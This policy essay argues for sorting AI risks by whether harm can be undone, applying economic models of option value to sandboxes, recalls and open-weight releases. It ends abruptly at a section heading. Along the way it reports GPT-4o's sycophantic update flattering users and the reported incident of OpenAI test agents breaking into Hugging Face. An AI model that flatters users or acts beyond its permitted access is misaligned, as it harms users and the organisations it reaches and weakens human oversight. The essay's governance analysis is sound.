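# Sorting AI risks by reversibility: trials for recoverable harms, prior approval for irreversible actions

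## The proposal and the terms it depends on

Sorting AI risks by reversibility is an approach to regulation that starts with whether people could undo the harm an action might cause. AI developers may experiment under supervision if the harm could be undone, but they need permission beforehand if it could not.

Two OpenAI releases show the difference. In April 2025 the company shipped an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on a Friday and the fault was clear by Sunday. On Monday the company began returning everyone to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In August 2025 OpenAI published two other models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. Attackers could retrain these to ignore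 their safety training, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. Taking down the download page would not help much either because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, copies survive wherever people have stored or rehosted them.

### The scheme and its parts

Under the proposal, someone sorts each action a developer wants to take into one of two tracks. An action goes on the trial track if its possible harm is recoverable, meaning that people can notice it, stop it, and largely repair or compensate for it afterwards. The developer may then experiment under supervision, and the scheme relies on correcting any harm later. An action goes on the approval track if it is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo its important effects in time at a cost anyone would pay. The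 developer must then wait for a named body's permission. The economic reason for the split is the option value of waiting, which is the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more.

The main tool of the trial track is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised test of a product under limits on time, scale or users, sometimes with relief from certain rules. Sandboxes became popular in financial technology and then spread to transport, energy and health. The UK and Norway already had them for AI products before the European Union required them, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). The EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, defines a sandbox more narrowly, as a framework in which providers develop and test an AI system for a limited time, under a plan they have agreed with the authority (European Commission, *Article 3*).

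After-the-fact correction covers incident reports, withdrawal, repair, penalties and liability once a product is in use. EU law distinguishes withdrawal from recall. A withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall retrieves, disables or takes out of service a system that organisations already have, so it works only if somebody can still reach the system.

Prior approval, often called gating, puts the review before the action. Carpenter and Ezell, of Harvard University, use the term "approval regulation" for schemes in which the government grants a licence based on experiments the developer must run. Drug regulation is the standard example. They doubt that simply copying it would suit the most advanced AI, partly because the regulated product is hard to define. The idea is still under discussion. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block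 unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from US Senate negotiators that would let the government block unsafe models.

The most common candidate for prior approval is publishing model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Publishing them for anyone to download is called an open-weight release. A hosted model instead stays on its provider's computers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. The provider can monitor use, cut off abusers, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them for each downloaded copy.

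Any sorting scheme will sometimes make mistakes. A false clearance lets a dangerous action go ahead, either by not requiring approval or by wrongly granting it. A false block stops or delays a safe action. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) calls these errors mistaken green-lighting and mistaken red-lighting, and models the regulator's choice using the ratio of the expected loss from a false block to the expected loss from a false clearance. The regulator should block the action if the ratio is low enough, allow it if the ratio is high enough, and wait and monitor if the ratio falls in an "amber band" between the two. The width of that band depends on how well the available science can tell dangerous products from safe ones. If it cannot tell them apart at all, the band disappears, and the regulator should block whenever the ratio is below one.

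A sandbox belongs in the amber band because its limits on duration and scale also limit the harm a false clearance can cause. An irreversible action has no such limit, so it lowers the ratio towards the red light, by an amount that depends on how bad the harm would be.

### Between precaution and permissionless innovation

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should act against a possible harm before they have proof of it. It emerged in West German environmental policy in the 1970s. By Kaivanto's count, it now has more than twenty definitions, which differ greatly in what they require.

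The usual weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This demand is fairly modest because it covers only measures that are worth their cost and does not specify who must prove what.

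The strong form is the Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists agreed in Wisconsin in January 1998. The Science and Environmental Health Network convened them and published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement calls for precaution whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment. It drops the weak form's reference to cost and its restriction to serious or irreversible damage, and it puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. Kaivanto describes a stricter version from 2002 that forbids a risky activity until science shows that the damage will not occur, which, read literally, is a higher standard of proof than criminal courts use.

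Permissionless innovation sets the opposite default. Its best-known advocate, the policy analyst Adam Thierer, argues in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) that people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies, and that lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law can deal with problems as they appear. He gives two relevant reasons. Forbidding trial and error also prevents people from learning from their errors, and precaution misses faults that show up only in use.

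The GPT-4o episode is decent evidence for the second reason. OpenAI's tests before launch generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company overruled them, and the problem became clear only after the general rollout. An approval body with the same test results might well have approved the release. But the episode supports Thierer's remedy only because OpenAI still controlled the model. A product recall, which is on his list, does little once outsiders have copied a model's weights.

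The two camps disagree less about irreversible harm than their slogans suggest. The Rio Declaration names it, and Thierer lists it with catastrophic harm and direct threats to life among the features that can justify the most extreme controls. He also accepts precaution as the right default for autonomous weapons. The proposal can therefore borrow from both camps, applying Thierer's default to recoverable harms, with more supervision than he would probably like, and Wingspread's burden of proof to irreversible actions.

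That leaves a dispute about who must prove which side of the line a case falls on. Thierer wants critics to prove the risk before anyone restricts a product. Someone who takes the Wingspread view would want the developer to prove that it could undo the harm. Unless a scheme settles this in advance, the same dispute will recur over every borderline case.

### Why severity is a different question

Severity is how bad a harm is, and reversibility is whether anyone can repair it. A harm can be severe or irreversible without being both, but the two are easy to confuse because the worst harms people worry about tend to be both.

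| | Recoverable | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | An AI agent deletes a large retailer's order records and halts its sales for a day. Engineers restore the records from a backup, and the agent's supplier pays for the lost trade. | A developer publishes the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. |
| **Mild** | An update makes a hosted chatbot long-winded. The provider restores the earlier version. | A developer publishes the weights of a small model that adds almost nothing to what people can already do. |

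A regulator who sorts by severity cares which row an action is in. One who sorts by reversibility cares about the column.

OpenAI's own testing would put gpt-oss in the bottom right cell. Before the release, the company trained versions of the larger model for biological and cyber misuse. Those versions stayed below what OpenAI calls High capability, its threshold for a significant increase in the risk of severe harm. On most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model already came close to the same performance. So the marginal risk, meaning the risk an action adds to what people could already do without it, looked small. A rule based on reversibility alone would still have held the release for approval. This is a weakness of the pure rule, because many irreversible actions hardly matter. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies the actions of AI agents by how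 far people can reverse them. It gives the example of a public message, which readers do not forget just because it is deleted. The paper treats reversibility as a separate question to ask alongside severity, not as a replacement for it.

The left-hand column can mislead, because withdrawing a model does not undo what it did. If a user gave up a medicine because the flattering version of GPT-4o had approved of the idea, restoring the old version would not have restored that person's health. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) ranks kinds of harm by irreversibility, with ecological harm at the top, and treats most financial harm as recoverable through compensation or aid. Victims may still struggle for a few months before the money arrives.

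Some existing rules already treat the two questions separately. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a risk had to meet five criteria to get the closest tracking. One was severity, which OpenAI set at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Another was that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had since overhauled its safety controls.

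The EU AI Act mostly sorts AI risks by criteria other than reversibility. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and its high-risk class consists largely of listed uses, such as hiring staff or detecting cheating in exams. Reversibility is one of eleven criteria in Article 7 that the European Commission must weigh before it adds a use to the list. But this criterion does almost nothing to distinguish serious candidates, because the Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and under the same article harm to any of these never counts as easily reversible.

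Critics of the Act don't necessarily favor sorting risks by reversibility. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, traces the Act's risk classes to the precautionary principle and recommends case-based rules for specific applications. Such rules work for a hiring tool but are harder to apply to published model weights, which have no particular application until someone downloads them and chooses one.

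A 2026 amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, comes nearer to the distinction. It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, including systems whose makers have not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Under its recitals (the explanatory part of an EU law), a provider that keeps effective control of its system should correct misuse as reports come in, while the provider of an open-source release need only make corrections that are reasonable given how it distributed the system. The duty to correct misuse is therefore weaker once the provider gives up control, and the amendment does not make up for this by requiring approval before release.

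US policy in 2026 went against the proposal. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that, under federal guidelines for testing powerful models before release, makers of leading closed models would submit them voluntarily, while American open-weight models were exempt. One argument for this arrangement is that the best closed models are more capable and so could cause more severe harm. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates their lead at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Judged by reversibility, the exemption is backwards, because open-weight models, unlike closed ones, cannot be recalled after release.

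The published proposal most similar to the two-track scheme is *Beyond Remediation*, a preprint that calls a harm effectively irreversible when no one can restore things to a working equivalent within a time that matters for governance. It proposes four tracks. Existing remedies continue to cover ordinary product harms that people can repair. Irreversible harms to a few people fall under strict liability, which means the company pays whether or not it was careless. For irreversible harms that spread through society, developers must meet design requirements in advance, such as human oversight and labels showing where content came from. Economic policy deals with job losses from automation that works as intended. Irreversibility alone does not trigger a permission requirement, and for a harm that ruins one person's reputation, liability may well be more practical than prior approval.

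### What a designer has to decide

Anyone building such a scheme has to settle the following, roughly in this order, since the later choices lean on the earlier ones.

1. How much evidence to demand before an action, given how hard the action would be to undo.
2. How to test whether anyone could undo it, which includes asking who would do the work and how quickly.
3. Whether publishing weights always needs approval. There are steps between hosting and full publication, such as access for researchers only, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the choice among them as a safety measure in itself.
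4. Where to put the cut-off between the tracks. Most actions are partly reversible, so there is no natural gap to put it in.
5. Who assigns the class. The person or organisation that does this is the classifying body. Developers know the most about their own systems and gain the most from a lenient answer.
6. How to run the trial track: how many users, for how long, with whom watching, and who pays when something goes wrong.
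7. How to run the approval track. In the United States that includes a constitutional question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of weights should come with free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.
8. Which mistake to guard against more. Regulators in other fields have classed some risks too low and others too high, and paid for both.
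9. How to move an action from one track to the other, and what to do after a false clearance, when the weights are already out.

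## Why the ability to undo an action affects how much evidence to require first

The argument for demanding more evidence before an irreversible action comes from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked how a government should decide whether to allow building on wild land that nobody could later restore. In the same year Claude Henry considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. All three concluded that an official who ignores the prospect of better information about the consequences will approve too many irreversible projects.

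An official deciding whether to build a road through a forest can't know what the forest will be worth in thirty years. The official might therefore take the expected value, an average in which likelier outcomes count for more, and approve the road if the total is positive. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) proved that this shortcut produces irreversible decisions more often than it should, even for someone who is risk-neutral and so cares only about averages. The shortcut leaves out the benefit of waiting, which is that the official can build only if later information favours it, rather than learning it when the road can no longer be undone.

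Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value, another name for the option value of waiting. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes it as a notional tax on development, just large enough to lead an official who uses the shortcut to the right decision. The tax can be positive but too small to change the decision. The paper quotes Arrow and Fisher's 1974 warning that the fact that an action is irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken".

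### A two-period example

Suppose a product gives society a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but with probability p it is dangerous. A dangerous product does no harm in period one, but if it is still in circulation in period two, it gives no benefit and does harm of 200. At the end of period one, everyone learns whether the product is dangerous, even if no one has released it.

If the regulator can withdraw the product, releasing it now yields a benefit of 10 in period one. In period two it yields another 10 if it is safe and nothing if it is dangerous, because the regulator takes it off the market. If p is the probability that the product is dangerous, the expected total is 20 − 10p. Waiting gives up the first 10 and leaves 10 − 10p, so releasing now is better by 10 for any p. Even a product that is more likely than not to be dangerous should be released, as long as withdrawal is free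 and complete and the harm starts only after people know about it. These are strong conditions, and a real trial has to come close to meeting them.

If nobody can withdraw the product, releasing it now is worth 20 − 210p. That is 10 − 200p more than waiting is worth, so waiting is better only when p exceeds 5%.

| Probability that the product is dangerous | Irreversible release now | Wait, then decide | Better choice |
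|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 13.7 | 9.7 | Release |
| 7% | 5.3 | 9.3 | Wait |
| 12% | −5.2 | 8.8 | Wait |

At a 7% risk, an official who used the shortcut would approve the release because its expected value is positive, at 5.3. Arrow, Fisher and Henry identified this error, which occurs here at every risk between 5% and about 9.5%, the point where the expected value of release falls to zero. At 3%, release is the right decision, even though it is irreversible and waiting would provide information.

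The regulator needs no evidence about p for the reversible release, but for the irreversible one it needs enough evidence to bring p below 5%. How much testing that takes depends on the product.

Most cases fall between the two. If withdrawal fails with probability f, release beats waiting by 10 − 200pf, and the tolerable risk becomes 5% divided by f. That risk is 10% if withdrawal fails half the time and 50% if it fails one time in ten. The result also depends on the other two numbers. If the product earned 100 in each period, the regulator could accept an irreversible release at any risk up to 50%. Choosing a working cut-off depends on estimating the losses from error.

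### Whether people learn by waiting or by using the product

The example assumes that the truth becomes known after one period regardless of what anyone does. Economists who have modelled AI regulation disagree about this assumption, and much of their policy advice depends on it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that knowledge comes with time. Their economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, which in their model means that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If the disaster comes, the sectors that have adopted the technology try to switch back, and some of them can't. A planner acting for society should let a sector adopt it when

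extra output now > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, η is the probability that the sector could not switch back, and L is the long-run loss from being stuck. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and the planner would adopt the technology as soon as it produced more than the old one, no matter how likely the disaster was.

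Each year without a disaster lowers μ, even if nobody uses the technology. The planner therefore starts with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and adds the others as μ falls. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the probability of disaster starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, half the adopting sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if output grows by 2.6% a year under the new technology, against 2% under the old, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

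In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, but only when the damage it could do is large. They assume that damage is proportional to the technology's capability, so faster progress means a worse disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay sacrifices comparatively little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth calls for more adoption.

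The 40- and 60-year figures are unreliable as forecasts, because the 20% is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts and the paper gives no source for its assumption that half the sectors get stuck. The model's structure is more useful than these numbers. Firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, and the tax that would correct this is proportional to both η and the damage they don't bear. Severity and irreversibility multiply each other, so a scheme based on only one of them will misjudge many cases.

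Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a policy they call a regulatory sandbox, although it involves no supervised test. Sectors with low potential damage adopt freely, and the rest must wait until a set date. This resembles a two-track scheme, except that it sorts sectors by potential damage rather than by reversibility. They analyse it with the same η for every sector, so sorting by reversibility would have no effect in their analysis.

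The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people learn about harm from use. In his model the chance of detecting a harmful technology equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so if nobody uses it, nobody learns anything. When adoption is reversible, the best choice is to adopt fully or not at all, and full adoption pays if

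(b − μd) + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

where b is the benefit per period, d the damage per period, μ the probability of harm and δ the weight on the second period. The first bracket is the expected result in period one. The rest is the gain from keeping a technology that has turned out to be safe. The first bracket can be negative, in which case society accepts an expected loss in order to find out. With a benefit of 10, damage of 50 and equal weight on both periods, a regulator who expected to learn nothing should accept a risk of up to 20%. One who learns from use should accept up to 33%.

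When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn from use can be a reason to adopt or a reason to hold off, because adopting the technology produces information but also commits society to it. Gans compares each case with that of a regulator who expects to learn nothing. In the table below, an optimist is a regulator who would adopt the technology on current evidence, and a pessimist is one who wouldn't.

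| How people learn | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for an optimist; faster for a moderate pessimist |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

It is odd for a pessimistic regulator to speed up adoption. This regulator expects the technology to do more harm than good, but still permits a small irreversible rollout in order to learn about its effects.

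Fisher and Hanemann had already pointed out that the right assumption has to be determined empirically. Oil companies drill exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore field is worth exploiting, but biologists study a forest plant to find out whether it has medicinal uses, and clearing the forest doesn't help them. Fisher and Hanemann thought that separate research usually resolves doubts about environmental damage.

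GPT-4o's flattery became clear only in general use, but OpenAI could test gpt-oss for biological misuse before release. Gans adds that laboratory tests can catch a product's direct effects but may miss what happens when people change their behaviour in response. For example, a generative AI tool may demotivate students at first but later give them new ways to learn, and a short test would show only the loss of motivation.

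Developers can sometimes learn from a model's use before taking an irreversible step. For example, a developer can offer a hosted model for some months, watch what people do with it, and then publish the weights. A hosted trial reveals less about what outsiders could do by retraining the weights, which is better studied in the laboratory.

The amount of use needed to learn anything about a product also matters. In the two-period example, if only a full release of the irreversible product reveals the truth, the regulator learns nothing by waiting and should release it at any risk up to 9.5%. If a trial on 1% of users is enough, the threshold goes back to 5%, because above that risk the regulator does better to start with the trial. But this works only if the product stays with the 1%, which a developer can't ensure once it has handed out the weights.

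### Testing, taxes and withdrawal

If people learn from use, someone has to decide how many users to expose. Unregulated developers will expose too many, since others bear most of the harm. Economists' usual remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a producer for the damage it does to other people. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that such a tax fails when the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk.

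In their model, the developer sincerely thinks its algorithm less harmful than the regulator does, and the regulator can't observe that belief. The developer can release the algorithm to everyone in period one or try it on a limited number of users, which the paper calls beta testing. A larger test is more likely to produce useful information. The best policy has two stages:

1. The regulator compares the expected harm to everyone with the benefit to users. If the benefit is at least as large, it allows full release. Otherwise it caps the number of users at the point where exposing one more would cost more in expected harm than the extra information is worth.
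2. After the test, the regulator either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm.

A tax on actual harm would work if the developer and the regulator held the same beliefs. But a developer that is sure its algorithm is harmless expects to pay nothing, so the tax doesn't deter it. The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm it expects. The right charge still depends on the developer's beliefs, partly because an optimistic developer expects more from a test and so wants a bigger one than the regulator does. If the regulator asks about those beliefs, developers will pretend to be more worried than they are, because worried developers pay less. A cap on licences avoids this problem because an optimistic developer will sell as many as the cap allows, so the regulator can set it using only its own estimate of the risk.

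That last step is also the weak point. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so only the regulator's estimate counts in the model. A regulator that was too pessimistic would impose its mistake on every developer. The paper cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release in April 2026, as evidence that companies do run such tests, but one company's choice is weak evidence about whether a regulator would set the right cap.

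The two-stage rule also assumes that the developer can withdraw the algorithm. For irreversible releases, Guerreiro and colleagues reduce the rule to a single decision, allowing the release only if the expected benefit at least equals the expected harm. They do this by giving the second period no weight, which makes the choice now-or-never and removes the option value of waiting. This amounts to the shortcut that Henry criticised. The paper supports the trial track well but is of little use for the approval track.

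An earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2023), instead recommended that regulators combine mandatory tests with liability for harm if testing was cheap. The 2026 version argues against relying on liability largely because developers may honestly expect to do no damage. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charging for harm afterwards can work well when developers know the risks better than the regulator and the two broadly agree.

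In *Regulation with Experimentation*, E. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) ask how to combine approval, withdrawal and liability. In their model, a firm pays for tests before launching a product, and evidence keeps arriving after the launch. The ideal policy sets three cut-offs for the probability that the product is good. The firm should stop testing if the probability falls below the first, launch if it rises above the second, and withdraw the product if it later falls below the third. The withdrawal cut-off is no higher than the launch cut-off, so a product can stay on the market with weaker evidence than it needed to get there.

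The best mix of approval, withdrawal and liability depends on how much a good product benefits people other than its maker. When that benefit is small, Henry and colleagues would set approval and withdrawal at their ideal levels and use liability to discourage firms from testing too many doubtful products. When the benefit is large, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, liability would discourage worthwhile experiments, so the regulator should drop liability and be more lenient about both approval and withdrawal.

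This leniency makes sense because withdrawal ends the losses in the paper's model. An open-weight release can't be withdrawn, so the approval decision alone has to prevent losses, and the launch cut-off should be higher. The paper therefore doesn't support lenient approval for open weights.

Some activities, such as a merger between two companies, are possible but expensive to undo. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study such activities in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, assuming that further information arrives only once the activity is under way. They work out when a regulator should promise in advance never to reopen its decision. Regulators who rely on later correction therefore also need to consider whether it would be worth the cost.

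### When the prospect of learning does not favour waiting

Larry Epstein showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) that people who expect to learn more shouldn't always keep more options open. For example, someone may have to decide how much to save before finding out which investments will do well. Saving more keeps more options open. Better information will make the savings earn more, which is a reason to save more, but it will also make the saver richer later, which is a reason to spend more today. Someone who strongly prefers steady spending will save less if they expect better information, and so keep fewer options open.

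Epstein gave a mathematical condition under which the prospect of learning favours flexibility. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, confirms that the effect fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods. But it finds that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, including whenever information is worth more to someone with more flexibility. Epstein's result therefore shows that the 1974 argument doesn't always hold, but the argument still applies in many ordinary cases.

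Information can also help after an irreversible release, and this exception may matter more for AI. Suppose nobody can withdraw the product in the two-period example, but once people know it is dangerous they can spend 30 on a defence that cuts the harm from 200 to 50. When the probability of danger is low, nobody would build the defence on suspicion alone. Without any prospect of learning, the regulator should then refuse release above 9.5%, as before. With the prospect of learning, the defence and remaining harm from a dangerous product total 80, and release is better than waiting at any risk up to 12.5%. At risks between 9.5% and 12.5%, the regulator should therefore allow immediate release if people can expect to learn whether the product is dangerous, and refuse it if they cannot.

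Some harms can be repaired faster than others. If a published model is good at finding software flaws, companies can patch the flaws in software they still maintain. A defence against a new pathogen would probably take much longer. Gans also argues that when adoption is reversible, the more a regulator invests in limiting harm, the less it gains from speeding up adoption in order to learn.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes precaution against irreversible harm as a premium for keeping things as they are while new information comes in. He thinks the premium is often worthwhile, but has also long argued that delay can do irreversible harm. If a regulator delays an effective drug, some patients die whom it would have saved. The OECD extends the point to money. Owners may never recover what they spent on equipment with only one use, such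 as a fishing fleet, and the cost of a policy can be irreversible in the same way.

This is a good objection to a rule that treats only the release as irreversible, so the rule should also count the permanent losses from waiting. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, stated that a company should invest only when deferring the project costs more than the information from waiting is worth. The two-period example applies the same test. Waiting forfeits the 10 that the product would have earned in period one, and the information is worth 200p because it prevents that much expected harm. If the units are lives, the 10 people who die during the wait are lost as permanently as the 200, and the calculation already includes them. A drug that would save 100 people in each period should go out at any risk up to 50%, even if nobody could ever withdraw it.

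A delay can also forfeit more than one period's benefit. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on an effective altruism forum, notes that waiting can mean missing an opportunity entirely. For instance, a developer might lose its funding during a long review and never release the product. If waiting means the product is never released, the tolerable risk in the example rises from 5% to 9.5%, because the regulator has no later decision in which to use the information.

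## How to test whether an AI action can be undone

In the two-period example, the risk a regulator can accept depends on how likely a withdrawal is to fail. To estimate that for a real case, the regulator first has to decide what to classify. A company may be able to withdraw a model one day but not the next, so the model may be the wrong thing to classify, even though developers test and document models one at a time.

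Moonshot, a Chinese developer, opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. During those eleven days, it could have switched the model off for everyone. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) finds that the time before weights were published varied widely across five releases. OpenAI took 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish its largest version, while the weights for Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss were published the day the models were announced. If a regulator had to put Kimi K3 in a single class, it would have had to either delay a hosted service that Moonshot could withdraw or approve the release of weights that Moonshot could not withdraw.

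The test therefore applies to an action, such as hosting a model, connecting it to outside systems, using it inside the company or publishing its weights. The result also depends on what the AI is permitted to do. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) distinguishes AI that only advises, AI that starts a workflow and AI that takes irreversible actions itself. One model can do all three. If it drafts a bank transfer, a clerk can delete the draft, but if it sends the transfer, the bank may never get the money back.

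Classifying actions takes more work than classifying models, and it gives developers a reason to split a risky step into several that look harmless. A regulator can limit the work by requiring a new classification only when a developer changes who can use the model or what it has access to. The regulator can address splitting by judging each new step together with the ones before it.

### Four questions

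A workable test asks four things about an action:

1. Can someone recall it?
2. Will people notice the harm before it spreads?
3. Can anyone restore the victims?
4. Do small harms build up into one that nobody can reverse?

An AI model can be recalled only if someone can reach every copy and has the authority to shut it down. Hosted models usually meet this condition, but models with published weights don't. The US government relied on that control over hosted models in June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw two of them. Restoring an earlier version can still be difficult. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) points out that a model may depend on particular data transformations and search indexes, so the company has to record the whole configuration and roll it all back together. A regulator could ask the developer to demonstrate a rollback before launch instead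 of describing one.

Even a perfect recall only helps once somebody knows there is a problem. Suppose a hosted feature harms 10 people a day. The provider notices after five days and needs one more day to withdraw it, so the number of victims is

10 × (5 + 1) = 60

If nobody can withdraw the feature, the count passes 3,650 after a year and keeps rising. Noticing the problem still has some value because people can warn each other, but it no longer lets anyone stop it.

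The example also suggests that noticing the problem sooner would help more than speeding up the withdrawal. Noticing after two days instead of five would spare 30 people, while cutting the withdrawal from a day to an hour would spare about 10.

Providers often test a new version by first sending it a small share of traffic and comparing the results, which engineers call a canary release. How much this limits harm depends on how the provider detects it. For example, if an audit on day five reveals the fault, a canary release to a tenth of the users harms 6 people instead of 60. If the provider reacts only after 50 victims have complained, the same release runs for fifty days and harms 51.

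Some harms happen too fast for people to step in and undo them. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the example of a deepfake that goes viral in the last days of an election campaign. AI agents can act even faster. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Spread evenly over 48 hours, that is about 350 events an hour. At that rate, about 2,100 events would have happened before a security team that took six hours to respond could act.

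Anyone estimating the five days in the example should also count the time until someone with authority decides to act, because an alarm may not lead to action. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27 to suspicious activity, which responders traced to OpenAI's agents. The on-call staff decided the test could continue. An internal team had seen some of the same behaviour a month earlier.

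Restoration concerns the people already harmed. Several lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to the suicides of teenagers. If that is right, the company can change the chatbot within a day and pay damages, but it can't undo the deaths. In other cases a remedy exists but the victims don't get it. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that the burden of correcting harm after the fact falls on victims first, and that people who can't afford lawyers, or who each lose only a little, may never recover anything. The regulator should therefore ask whether the people the system is likely to harm could actually get compensation, not just whether the law provides for it.

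Build-up is the easiest of the four to miss, because each case looks minor on its own. If a public-benefits tool underpaid 50,000 households by $40 a month, few of them would sue over $40. After three years, each household would be short $1,440 and the government would owe $72 million. Refunding the money wouldn't give a family back a home it had lost by falling behind on the rent.

A good answer to one question can partly make up for a bad answer to another. A company can't unsend a thousand wrong invoices, but that matters little because it can cancel them and refund whoever paid. Withdrawing an action quickly, however, doesn't help someone it has permanently injured. An action counts as irreversible if it has an important effect that can't be recalled and nobody can repair the harm to the people affected, whether the effect comes at once or builds up over time.

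### The test applied to seven actions

The classes below are provisional, since most of them depend on how capable the model is and what it can reach.

| Action | Recall | Noticing | Restoring victims | Build-up | Likely track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting a chatbot | Yes, within hours or days | Usually, though slow effects on users are easy to miss | Mostly, but not after a death | Possible, such as emotional dependence | Trial |
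| Letting an agent act on outside systems | The agent, yes; its completed actions, often no | Only if monitoring keeps pace | Backups help with deleted data, not with leaked data | Yes, if it leaves credentials behind | Trial with narrow permissions; approval for broad ones |
| Using a tool to decide public benefits | Yes, if caseworkers can take over | Poor, if claimants rarely appeal | Money, yes; a lost home, often no | Yes | Trial with outside audits and automatic repayment |
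| Using a model internally for AI research | The model, yes; the discoveries, no | Outsiders can't see it | Unclear, since the harm may come through later models | Yes, because each model helps build the next | Approval above a set capability |
| Publishing a dangerous training method | No | Often only after someone uses it | Depends on the use | Yes, as others improve it | Approval |
| Theft of weights | No | Uncertain | Depends on the use | Yes | Neither; regulate storage |
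| Open-weight release | No | Partial, since private copies are out of sight | Depends on the use | Yes, as people alter the copies | Approval, at least for capable models |

The public-benefits tool is on the trial track only because of its conditions. Without outside audits, the agency would probably learn about underpayments from the few claimants who appeal. Automatic repayment matters because the people who most need the money are often the least able to claim it.

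Theft doesn't fit either track, because thieves won't seek approval. The scheme has to classify something the developer does instead, such as keeping a dangerous model on a poorly protected network. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* lists some past security failures. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models belonging to xAI, another developer. A company can revoke leaked access, which ends the leak if nobody has copied the weights in the meantime, but it can't take back design information a hacker has already learned.

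A stolen or published training method is also slower to use than weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model at once, but someone with only the method still needs data, computing power and months of work. That delay gives defenders time, so a regulator might accept somewhat more risk from a published method than from downloadable weights. But the regulator can't assume the delay will stay the same, because computing power gets cheaper.

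### What remains after the provider switches a model off

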